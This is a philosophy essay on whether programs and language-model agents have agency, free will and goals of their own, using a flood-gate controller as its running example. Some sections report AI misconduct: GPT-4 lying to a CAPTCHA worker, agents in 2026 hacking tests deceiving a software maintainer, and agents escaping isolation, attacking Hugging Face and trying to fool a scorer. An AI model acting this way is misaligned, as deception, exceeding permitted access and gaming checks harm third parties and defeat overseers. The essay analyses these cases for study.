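Cyr and Gilley (2025) reply in *No Easy Compatibilism* that List's view escapes the threat from determinism only by giving up something List never openly gives up. The threat is an argument by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in which N*p* means "*p* is true and nobody has ever had a choice about it". *P* describes the world before there were people, *L* states the laws of nature, and *Q* describes something a person does today. If determinism is true, *P* and *L* together entail *Q*, so N(*P* → (*L* → *Q*)). Nobody has a choice about the distant past, so N*P*, and therefore N(*L* → *Q*). Nobody has a choice about the laws, so N*L*, and therefore N*Q*.

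*No Easy Compatibilism* compares List's diner, in effect, to someone playing a video game. Two next states seem possible to the player because either of two strings of code could have produced the current screen. But only one string is running, and it leads to only one next state. A player who found this out would rightly conclude that the other state had never been a genuine alternative. What List calls an open option would then reflect only the player's ignorance. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue, from assumptions List accepts, that determinism in physics does close the agent's options.

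I find the video game objection hard to answer if "possible" means possible given all the facts. List's best reply is that people rarely mean this when they ask what somebody could have done. In any case, if the objection succeeds, a person in a deterministic world has no more alternatives than the gate controller, so it doesn't distinguish programs from people.

Even if the levels argument succeeds, it doesn't give the controller alternatives. Describing the diner more coarsely made more than one option possible for her. But if we ignore the controller's circuits and describe only its forecast, the water level, its predictions and *w*, those still fix the setting. List accepts that determinism at the psychological level, unlike determinism in physics, would undermine free will, so by his standard the controller fails the second condition.

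A person can be predictable and still have a choice. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, so his friends can predict his order, but he could still ask for wine. Standard theories of choice allow for people who act against their own preferences. The controller, by contrast, could take the setting with the worse score only through a fault.

An engineer could easily make the path branch by having the program take the second-best setting one time in a hundred, at random. Two settings would then be possible given the same forecast and the same *w*, but she would only have added chance. List faces a version of this problem for people, because if Luther could equally have retracted, his refusal may look like a fluke. List answers that both courses were possible but Luther endorsed only one. This sensible answer implies that branching alone is worth little. The other ninety-nine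 settings are no more the program's own choice than they were before the engineer's change.

Language models are a real example. They usually use a random-number routine to draw each word from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different replies. The routine is typically deterministic, and an engineer who restores its starting number can often reproduce the reply. The model's behaviour is then fixed at the level of code but open at the level of requests and goals, as List's account requires. A die could provide the same openness, so the argument that the program makes a choice has to rest on the other two conditions.

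### The chess computer

List denies that a chess computer has free will, even though it seems to choose when it scores every legal move and plays the best one. One can equally describe it as a machine that passes from each position to exactly one next position, without mentioning goals or options. He says the same of a thermostat. He would attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as a chooser were clearly the better explanation.

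The chess example is less convincing than the thermostat. Nobody could list the computer's next position for every possible position, because there are too many. In practice, we have to describe the computer as moving to whichever position scores best by its objective function, which seems to reintroduce the goal. List concedes in a footnote that one might argue this. His verdict is also hard to reconcile with Dennett's chess example, in which a human opponent has to rely on the intentional stance.

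The gate controller is an easier case. Its rule fits on one line, and a councillor can work out the noon setting by hand from the predictions. Anyone who knows that one setting scores 31 and the other 22 learns nothing more from being told that the program wants to prevent a flood. The worry about the objective function applies here too, since the rule contains the scoring formula. But a rule can pick out the lowest value of something without anyone choosing. Light passing from air into water follows the path that takes the least time, and physicists use this fact to calculate the path without supposing that light chooses it.

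Unlike light, the controller calculates what the alternatives would lead to, and the results determine what it does. Premise 2 is true if "select" means only this, but false if it means choosing in List's sense, which the controller, like the chess computer and the thermostat, does not do.

### Language-model agents

Suppose a traveller tells a language-model agent to arrange a trip for no more than 600 euros. The air fare rises overnight, and in the morning the agent cancels the hotel and books a hostel. The obvious explanation is that it registered the new fare and was trying to stay within the budget. The traveller could not learn why the booking changed from a list of the model's billions of parameters. This intentional explanation has no convenient alternative like the controller's formula, so by List's rule the agent is a serious candidate for free will.

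List leaves open whether any current system qualifies. But the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents powered by large language models and concluded that generative AI meets all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. The Debrief quotes him as saying that people must assume the latest agents have free will in order to understand and predict them.

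That claim is probably too strong for routine work. If an agent books the cheapest flight because the user asked for it, we can predict the booking just as well by assuming that the agent follows its instructions. The hostel is a better example, because no instruction mentioned hostels.

List's second counterfactual also gives a way to check whether the budget really controlled the agent's choice. One can keep the goal the same and change only the wording, from "no more than 600 euros" to "600 euros at most". If the agent now keeps the hotel and overspends, the wording made the difference, not the supposed goal. List acknowledges the objection that language models may give inconsistent answers to differently phrased prompts. In reply, he cites the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might well help a model predict text, and that whether models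 have them is largely an empirical matter. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that encode places and dates, and representations that stayed stable when the prompt changed. These findings are decent evidence for something like beliefs, but much weaker evidence for goals, because a model can represent where cities are without preferring to go to any of them.

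### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that no such evidence could show that a program acts. He begins with the Alignment Research Center's pre-release test of GPT-4. The model needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The testers had nudged it at several points but had not directly told it to lie. Calderonio asks whether the lie was the machine's action.

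Calderonio imagines a car factory where a person presses a button to start each production cycle and robots do the rest. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that they decided to adapt, because they were executing a program that provided for adaptation from the beginning. He argues that pressing the button starts a "compulsory cycle", which the system cannot oppose, so nothing in the cycle is an action. He thinks the same is true of a factory that could make any object on request, because somebody would still have to press the button and name the object.

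An obvious objection is that people respond to triggers too. Calderonio considers someone who wakes to an alarm clock every day. He says the alarm isn't her start button because she can stay in bed despite the impulse to get up. She can also change her plans for the day, while the factory can only build the car or fail.

But if determinism is true, her brain and the laws of physics allow no other outcome on the morning she gets up, and she can no more oppose the process than the robots can oppose theirs. If being unable to oppose a process means that nothing in it is an action, she doesn't act either. Calderonio could reply that she can stay in bed in some other sense, for example because her state as an agent leaves both options open. That reply relies on something like List's levels, so he would have to examine each program at the agent level before concluding that it has no options. How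 the program started would no longer settle whether it acts. The argument therefore either implies that a determined human doesn't act or leaves open that some programs do.

Calderonio also considers a program with a clause that makes it disregard instructions at random. He denies that this would be genuine refusal, and the comparison with a die supports his conclusion. But his reason is that the programmer put the clause there, so any opposition to the instruction comes from the programmer's will. People also got their capacity to refuse from outside sources, including their genes and parents, without consenting to it, so by this reasoning their refusals would not be genuine either.

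He answers the comparison with parents by saying that children outgrow their dependence, whereas a program needs activation for every operation. The factory does need a button press for each car, but an engineer activated the gate controller only once, and the computer's own clock has triggered every setting since. That single activation was necessary for everything that followed. An anaesthetist's waking a patient in the morning is likewise necessary for the patient to sell his house that afternoon, but the sale is still the patient's action.

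Calderonio holds that delegation normally requires the receiver to accept the task, and that starting a program is mere activation because the program can't refuse. On this definition the council delegates nothing to the controller, though it does on the looser one, under which a passenger delegates to a driverless taxi. Calderonio notes that responsibility doesn't pass to someone whom the delegator forces to do a task. But a prisoner whom guards force to dig a ditch still acts when he digs it, even though his lack of acceptance may excuse him.

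A related objection is that most AI systems do nothing until somebody prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concluded from this dependence that machines act only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List replies that a system may have free will while it is choosing and be on standby the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He adds that some tasks keep a system active for very long periods, as when a drone watches a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. I think the reply works because a system can need someone to start it and still choose how to go on, just as a barrister may take no case until a client calls and still decide which witnesses to question.

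### If a simpler explanation turns up

The start button does not refute List's test, but the test favours attributing choice to a system when non-agential explanations are practically infeasible. Like Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction, it can therefore lead observers to attribute more agency to a system when they know less about it. If a fire destroyed every readable copy of the controller's source code, the townspeople would do best to take the intentional stance towards the controller, but it would be absurd to conclude that the fire had given it free will.

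List can avoid saying so, because he treats explanatory success only as evidence. The townspeople would have misleading evidence, and an engineer who recovered the code could correct them. The test is therefore fallible, as most tests are. On this view, complexity alone also can't constitute choice. If the engineers trained a neural network with a million parameters to copy the formula exactly, nobody could explain the gate's behavior from the parameters, but the one-line rule would explain it as well as before. The existence of a good non-agential explanation counts against choice, whether or not anybody has found it.

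Any verdict on a language-model agent is therefore provisional, because researchers may yet find a compact description of its behaviour that doesn't refer to beliefs or goals. They could in principle find one for people too, and List accepts that a deterministic psychology would force him to give up his view. He considers this unlikely, since genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour. There is no comparable evidence for language-model agents, which are much newer and whose internal workings researchers can examine.

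In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that a machine can be an agent even if its owner knows the algorithm and can predict everything it does. He counts behaviour as action if it can be explained both by causes and by reasons that the agent can give, and he holds that neither explanation rules out the other. He imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust. When she asks how it knows, it says that a mechanic found the rust at a check-up and told it to avoid water. If she can routinely talk to it like this, she can reasonably regard it as an agent.

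Hooker admits that someone who deals with a machine as an agent might think she is only playing along with clever programming. He replies that if it is rational to explain the machine's behaviour by reasons, people who choose to deal with it as an agent are committed to regarding it as one. This makes agency depend partly on how people decide to treat the machine, which is hardly more satisfactory than making it depend on what they don't know.

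His test at least sets a definite requirement for the gate controller. The controller could easily display a reason for each setting, such as "three-quarters open scores 22, a quarter open scores 31". But if a farmer asked why flood damage should count for 0.7 and his lost water for only 0.3, the controller would have no reason to display, and he would have to ask the council.

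## Whether a goal set by others can be the program's own

The farmer has to ask the council because the council chose *w*. Premise 3 of the argument for machine agency is that the controller's goal is still its own, in the sense that agency requires. People who reject this premise usually point out, as Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre did at the IVADO symposium, that a program's goals come from outside. Many human goals also come from outside, so we need to explain carefully what would make a goal anyone's own.

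Having a goal, originating it, endorsing it and being able to revise it don't always go together. Suppose a father gives his six-year-old daughter a violin and makes her practise. The goal of playing well soon guides what she does every afternoon, so she has the goal, although her father originated it. By sixteen she loves playing and is glad that she does, so she now endorses the goal. At twenty she wonders whether music is worth the hours, and she could give it up if she decided it wasn't, so she can revise the goal. A smoker's craving guides what he does, but he may wish he didn't have it, in which case he has a goal without endorsing it.

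The gate controller has a goal in the sense that the goal guides what it does. The council set that goal, and the program neither approves nor disapproves of *w* and cannot change it. Premise 3 is therefore true if agency requires only having a goal, and the dispute is about whether agency requires more.

### Where the goal came from

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that programs can pursue goals and even identify new ones, but that all of these goals rest on human ones. Her main example is software that monitors its user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it in advance, then suggests a helpline. She thinks the question of agency arises only for programs like this, which adjust what they do to reach a goal, and not for a chatbot with a few stock replies, though that also runs without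 human intervention.

Popa then asks whose goal the software pursues. Engineers who write about autonomy don't specify, but this software exists because its designers wanted people in distress to seek help. When the signs are ambiguous, it may overestimate the user's risk of self-harm, and the reason lies in the designers' aim rather than in how the software works. Some programs may set their own goals, but Popa replies that these would be sub-goals, which help overcome a particular difficulty in achieving what the designers wanted.

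In her view, a fox has survival and reproduction as goals even if it can't represent them, and no designer gave it these goals for a purpose. Artificial organisms would differ from the fox even if they could reproduce, because the overall goals of the research project would explain why their offspring existed. Scientists might build them to reproduce, for instance, because it used fewer resources than making every generation from scratch.

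Popa's last step relies on the conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed, which include acting according to a goal or norm. Popa argues that a flexible enough program qualifies because it behaves as if it were following a goal. However, "the goal does not belong to the AI itself" but to the people who researched, designed and approved the system. In Popa's view, only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own.

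So Popa denies that the program's goal is its own, but not that the program is an agent. A defender of machine agency could accept this, drop premise 3 and claim only minimal agency for the program. To support premise 4, the defender would then have to show that minimal agency is enough for a share in the outcome, which is much harder.

Popa's argument convincingly explains why the health software exists, but it is less clear that the argument settles whose goal the software pursues. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep for the shepherds' own purposes. Yet a collie that rounds up children is still doing what it wants to do, even though no shepherd ever wanted those children herded. Popa could answer that the collie enjoys herding, or that it has a life of its own to maintain. But then the dog's interests would make the goal its own, whether or not somebody had designed the dog.

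A goal need not have only one owner either. Two walkers can both have the goal of reaching a hut, even if one wants to go there only because the other suggested it. Showing that the goal belongs to the council therefore doesn't rule out that it also belongs to the controller.

Popa also considers philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, who would say that machines only appear to have purposes. Georg Henrik von Wright similarly argued that a causal process fully explains the colour pattern of a butterfly that mimics another species, even though people say the pattern is there to keep predators away. Popa replies that minimal agency is useful for separating learning systems from simple artefacts. A hammer's purpose is obvious from its shape, while the causes of a learning system's behaviour form a long chain that nobody fully understands. This reply, like List's test, risks making agency depend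 on what observers understand. It would also exclude the gate controller, whose workings can be written on one line.

A harsher verdict comes from Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, who distinguish three levels:

- Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the environment. A bacterium has it when it swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances.
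- Autonomous agency also requires the ability to generate, modify and prioritise one's own goals, to choose from an adequate range of worthwhile options, and to reflect critically on one's values.
- Moral agency belongs to those whom others can justifiably hold to moral requirements. A bear that steals food from campers is an agent, but not a moral agent.

Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems don't reach even the basic level of agency, because they operate within "pre-programmed objectives" and so only seem to have goals. But a bacterium didn't choose survival as its goal and can't replace it. It can only change how it pursues that goal, as a chess program does each time its opponent moves. So a fixed objective can't explain why the bacterium is an agent and the program is only a mechanism.

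They give two further reasons: living agents act through a body that they have to keep going, and language models such as ChatGPT rely on static data and don't adapt to new contexts. The first reason is about self-maintenance instead of who set the goal. As for the second, a model's parameters do usually stay fixed while it runs, but agents built on such models can now change their plans within hours in response to what they find, as the incident at Hugging Face in 2026 showed.

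Formosa and colleagues give a more useful account of autonomy. It draws on Harry Frankfurt, who held that an autonomous person wants things and also wants to have some of those wants. Other philosophers object that an oppressive upbringing can make people endorse the values that oppress them. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people with such an upbringing, because training imposes "values" that the systems can't critically revise.

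This comparison weakens their verdict on basic agency. A woman who grew up believing that she must always obey her husband may lack autonomy when she cooks the dinner he demands, but she is certainly an agent, and cooking it is her action. If AI systems are like her, the fact that their values came from others counts against their autonomy but not their basic agency.

Formosa and colleagues also allow that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency, even without consciousness. They think one promising method would combine learning from data with ethical principles that developers use to supervise the training. Since these principles would also come from outside the system, an external origin can't always rule out agency, even on their view.

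### Following orders

A call-centre worker has to keep every call under six minutes. She didn't set this target and may think it foolish, but when she hurries a caller off the line she is acting, and the target explains why. One real difference from the controller is that she may accept the target only because she wants her wages, which is a goal of her own, whereas the controller has no further goal that its formula serves. But her further goals also end somewhere. She wants wages to pay for heating, and heating to be warm, and she may have no further reason for wanting to be warm.

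A soldier ordered to hold a bridge also has a goal that someone else set, but he can judge the order before he carries it out. If he thinks it pointless, he can say so. If he is next ordered to shoot prisoners, he can refuse, and the law requires him to, although he may suffer badly for it. But if the council set *w* to 1, so that lost irrigation water no longer counted at all and the farms dried out, the controller would use that value exactly as it used 0.7.

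An engineer could make the program reject any *w* above 0.9. This would block the order but be a poor imitation of refusal, because the program couldn't consider whether 0.9 was the right limit. The soldier refuses because the prisoners are defenceless, and the same reason would lead him to refuse orders that nobody had foreseen.

People also get desires from evolution and upbringing, as Jeff Sebo pointed out at the symposium. Evolution gave us hunger, for example. Someone who fasts for religious reasons resists it, but she probably learned her religion from her parents. Nobody judges their goals free of outside influence, so we can't fairly demand that a program do so.

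If lightning damaged the controller's memory and changed *w* from 0.5 to 0.7, the controller would have a goal that no person set or wanted. This goal would be no more the controller's own than the old one was, so a goal need not be a program's own merely because nobody else set it. The collie example also showed that an agent can have a goal of its own that others instilled on purpose.

The remaining difference between the soldier and the controller is that the soldier can question his goal in light of other things he cares about and drop it as a result, while the controller can't. The history of a goal matters mainly when it damages this ability. If a hypnotist makes a woman want to give him her savings and prevents her from seeing anything odd about it, the wish isn't her own even if she says she endorses it, because he has bypassed the judgement she would otherwise have used. A new program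 has no earlier judgement to bypass, but a developer who retrained a working model to stop it objecting might be doing something similar.

Suppose engineers try to give the controller this ability by adding a routine that lowers *w* by 0.05 after every month in which the farmers complain more often than the townspeople. After three such months, *w* has fallen from 0.7 to 0.55. If the wet morning's predictions then came up again, the quarter-open setting would score 26.5 and the three-quarters setting 28, so the controller would open the gate only a quarter of the way. The program has changed its own *w*, but only to satisfy a rule about complaints that it can't question. In this case, Popa would be right to call the new *w* a sub-goal.

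Another routine could adjust the complaints rule, but that routine would itself be fixed. People also judge one goal by another, though their highest goal can change. The violinist may doubt at twenty whether music is worth the poverty, and wonder at forty whether it was worth giving up for money.

Even so, requiring the ability to question one's goals for all agency would be too strict. A toddler who wants the red cup can't question that goal, and neither can a fox that wants the chicken, but both act. Premise 3 is therefore true of the controller if it requires only the kind of goals that any agent must have, but false if it requires goals of one's own in the sense that adults have them.

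### Goals that nobody specified

Popa's claim that a program's self-set goals serve its designers' goals is harder to assess when the program does something its designers plainly didn't want. The two best-documented cases happened in the summer of 2026, when people were testing how well AI agents could hack. The reports on these incidents describe the agents as believing and wanting things, largely based on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

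The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a challenge on a simulated computer network and ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

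Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

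The second, much larger incident began in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

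Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into by the only method the instructions allowed. The agents soon found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

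METR used AI agents to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Of the 100, 97 joined to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 to help other agents. These numbers are rough, because METR had no time to inspect the classifications in detail and warns that its AI analysts often made mistakes.

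### A new goal or an unforeseen route

On one reading, the agents had acquired goals that no person gave them. AISI didn't want anyone to deceive a software maintainer, and OpenAI didn't want an attack on another company. METR found that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended and carried on anyway.

On the other reading, the programs pursued an objective that people had set, but in a way nobody foresaw. AISI takes this view of its own incident, writing that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set". Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls the conduct "genie behavior", which suggests the same reading, since genies in folk tales grant wishes in ways the wisher never intended.

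Some critics of machine agency would accept neither reading. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) argues that AI systems have their "intentions" set externally, and attributes unexpected behaviour to complex randomness or error. Randomness doesn't explain well why hundreds of agents sought the same information for days. Error explains it better, because the agents were wrong about the scorer. But someone who digs up his garden to find a treasure that isn't there is also in error, and his false belief and his goal together explain why he digs. The agents' behaviour can be explained in the same way.

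The second reading fits most of the evidence, but the phrase "an objective that people had set" needs qualifying. OpenAI wanted to measure skill, and the instructions specified a particular method for reaching a solution. The agents at Hugging Face pursued a pass by any means. Popa discusses a toy robot that injures a child while running around a flat to entertain them. That robot does what its makers intended but breaks a further norm, safety, whereas the agents abandoned what OpenAI intended altogether. They were more like a student who cheats in an exam. The teacher created the exam and the marks, but never wanted anyone to pursue marks without learning.

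One possible explanation is that training rewarded passes even when agents cheated. Developers would then have caused the goal without choosing it, a possibility people can miss if they assume that every goal belongs either to the designers or to the program. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. As in the lightning example, the goal of passing by any means would not be the agents' own just because no person chose it.

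### Evidence that would separate them

One could test this directly by removing the original objective, much as Kenton and colleagues did with their mouse, and seeing whether the subgoal persists. For example, OpenAI could have convinced every agent, halfway through, that it had already passed. If the agents then stopped studying the scorer, learning about it was only a means, but if they continued, it had probably become an end.

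Brief persistence would prove little, because a language model tends to continue any plan already in the text it is working from. A more informative test would be to start new agents with the same notes but no task and see whether they took up the project. In METR's account, an agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems would turn out to be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, which is a small hint that the attack was a means to an end. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

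Researchers could also offer an easier route that the rules allow. An agent that goes outside the rules only as a means to an end should usually take it. In some of AISI's runs, the agent took unsanctioned action even though it already had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Impossible tasks therefore can't fully explain such action, though the agent may only have misjudged which route was easier.

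Helping one another is the best candidate for a new goal among the agents, since their instructions concerned only their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, but many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One with much of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another, which seemed to expect a pass, abandoned such an experiment because the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit. Both decisions are consistent with an agent that puts its own score first and helps when it has little to lose.

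Other agents are harder to fit into this pattern. Some noted that a contribution would help only their peers and made it anyway, though they often gave up little by doing so. Researchers could test how much this help depends on having nothing to lose by comparing how readily agents volunteer when their own tasks are safe and when they are hopeless. They can't easily run this comparison on the main model involved, since OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and METR could not query it. The training records also matter, because one researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and if that training produced the help, the goal came from people.

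For premise 3, the agents that held back are more interesting than those that joined in. One agent judged the attack on Hugging Face malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or restart the company's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen access. Both seem to have rejected, for reasons other than the score, an action that might have improved it. Developers may well have trained these scruples into the models, but the soldier also learned his from other people. METR found that such hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did, and these two refused a means to their goal rather than the goal itself. An agent would give stronger evidence that a goal was its own if it questioned the assigned task itself, for reasons it also applied to other tasks, and then acted on its answer.

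## Whether an agent must have something to gain or lose

A program could question its assigned task and still have nothing to lose if it failed. Some philosophers would deny that such a program is an agent. On their view, which Xabier Barandiaran defended at the IVADO symposium, premise 3 requires the goal to belong to something that can fare well or badly. A goal that guides the program isn't enough, even if the program can revise it. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets this requirement, but the gate controller doesn't.

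### What a bacterium has

The view that an agent must have something to gain or lose belongs to enactivism, a movement in cognitive science that explains minds by starting from how living things sustain themselves. *Defining Agency*, a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, gives an influential enactive account of agency. They compared definitions from AI, robotics and biology, and found that these generally describe a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they derived three conditions for agency: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

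Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium does this without an observer to pick it out. Its metabolism produces the membrane around it, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the metabolism needs. More generally, Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down without the rest. A desk, a lamp and a pen, by contrast, make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Not every individual can depend on an observer in this way, because the observer would then need another observer, and so on without end.

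Normativity means that a system acts according to norms, which have to come from the conditions of its own continued existence. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, and if it fails for long enough, it dies. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. A planet has no such norms, since it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of a woman with Parkinson's disease are not actions either, because they serve no norm of hers, even though her own body produces them.

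Interactional asymmetry means that the system actively regulates its exchange with the world. Asking who supplies the energy doesn't capture this, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and still acts. Measuring movements doesn't capture it either, since someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues ask instead what changes the terms of the interaction. In slightly simplified notation, a system in state *S* and an environment in state *E* affect each other like this:

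*dS*/*dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*dE*/*dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*Q* stands for the conditions under which they interact. So far the two sides are on a par. The asymmetry comes from another equation, which holds only at certain times:

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*.

The system changes *p* from within, and the environment typically doesn't. For the bacterium, *p* could be how often it changes direction. While the sugar reaching it increases, it turns less often, so it tends to keep going towards the source. It has no map of the water and responds only to changes in how much sugar reaches it. By contrast, a kitten whose mother pulls it close benefits from the warmth but isn't acting, because the mother regulates its warmth.

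Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as changing the conditions rather than ordinary interaction. They also hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since the processes that sustain one another could be habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions. But they exclude systems that only optimise "an externally fixed function", because an agent must benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that affects whether it can carry on. The gate controller regulates how the reservoir and the river interact, but its formula is an externally fixed function, and a flood that ruined the town would leave the program unchanged.

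### ChatGPT and later systems

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the same conditions to ChatGPT. They found that it lacks individuality, because people build it, maintain it and supply its environment. Even identifying a candidate for the individual is hard, since it could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

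They also found that ChatGPT lacks normativity, because nothing it does puts its existence at risk and the measure of error that guided its training came from outside. They add that such a model can often find a mistake in its earlier answer when someone asks, but never does so unprompted. That is no longer true of newer reasoning models, which often stop and correct themselves. Their conclusion still holds, though, because these models correct themselves by a standard they got from training and have none that comes from their own survival.

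ChatGPT partly meets the condition of asymmetry. A prompt starts it, and it then produces the next word much as a ball rolls downhill. But each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it partly shapes its own path. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and the use of several models together can increase this asymmetry, but they deny that such extensions meet the other two conditions.

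They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency he has lost. But by their own conditions Leonard never lost it, because he has a body to keep alive and can go hungry. The notes only let him pursue longer plans. By the same conditions, adding memory to a language model wouldn't make it an agent.

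So their main reason applies to later systems too. In 2024 they also doubted that agents built on language models could manage long tasks, since small errors accumulate. That doubt is weaker now that the agents in the Hugging Face incident have pursued the same information for days. But a memory file and a week-long task don't give an agent more to lose, because the model's parameters are usually unchanged if it fails.

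An agent that had to earn money to pay for its own computing would be a harder case. If it worked poorly, it would run out of money and stop, much as a bacterium stops when it runs out of sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility that digital systems may yet develop genuine agency, though they think this would depend on how the processes are organised and not on scale alone.

### Acting on behalf of someone else

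Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, is much less willing to leave the possibility open. He argues that whatever an algorithm does, it does for someone else, because people supply its instructions, its data and its target. Training can make their influence indirect, but in his view it doesn't remove it. He draws three differences between organisms and algorithms:

- Organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and lipids, which fold and assemble correctly only in the cell's regulated interior. The membrane and the transport proteins that result keep the interior regulated. An algorithm spends no energy on persisting, and people can store, erase and reload it.
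- Organisms don't separate software from hardware. Engineers separate the two so that one computer can run almost any program. In a cell, the genes code for the enzymes that read the genes.
- Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and where they have to work out which problems matter. An algorithm lives in a "small world", in which people have already defined the variables, the rules and the target.

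Acting on someone's behalf doesn't rule out agency. A solicitor who sells a house for a client is certainly acting. But she also has a life and purposes of her own, and Jaeger has to show, using the three differences, that no algorithm could have anything comparable.

The gate controller does live in a small world, and its model did not include the farmers' canal. That description fits language-model agents less well. For example, the agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project may not have known at first that it was dealing with real people. Jaeger could reply that text reaches such an agent only through interfaces that people built, whereas an animal grows its own eyes. But then the important difference is that animals make themselves, and the size of an agent's world adds little to the argument.

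The separation of hardware from software also seems to matter mainly because of self-manufacture. A program that can move to another computer need not be harmed when the first one breaks. Being storable is weaker evidence, because bacteria can be frozen for years and swim again after thawing. A better contrast is that a running program usually does nothing to obtain the energy it uses, whereas a living bacterium obtains its own.

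Jaeger accepts that programmers can simulate self-manufacture. He thinks actual self-manufacture would require an algorithm to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, and he doesn't expect this soon, if ever.

### Living agency or agency as such

The bacterium is a good example of self-maintenance being enough for a simple kind of agency, but the case that every agent needs it is weaker. The tremors aren't actions because no goal guides them, which shows that action needs a goal, but not that the goal must come from the agent's own survival. Barandiaran and colleagues object to norms that exist only in an observer's judgement. That objection doesn't apply to the controller's *w*, which is a number inside the machine that affects where the gate goes, even though the council put it there.

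People also act when they have nothing to gain. A dying woman may leave her savings anonymously to a hospital she will never use. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice among organisms by the benefit to relatives or other members of the species, but this explains how the tendency evolved, and the individual still gains nothing. Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer. They think human goals ultimately serve to preserve an identity made up of habits and commitments, so the woman may be preserving herself as a generous person, even though she is about to die.

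If identity can be as loose as this, a language model with a stable character might seem to have one too. Enactivists reply that people's habits depend on what they do. Someone who stops acting generously gradually becomes less generous, whereas a model's parameters stay the same however it behaves in a conversation. This is a real difference, but it would shrink in a system that kept learning from its own behavior.

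Companies are a more familiar objection, since many accounts treat them as agents although they have no metabolism. They don't refute Barandiaran and colleagues, who require only some form of self-maintenance, and a company can go bankrupt. A company set up to make one film and then dissolve is a harder case, because it hires actors and signs contracts without trying to outlast the film. An enactivist could say that the interest belongs to the people behind the company. But then the company's agency would rest on interests that aren't its own, and a defender of machine agency could ask why the controller's agency can't rest on the council's interests.

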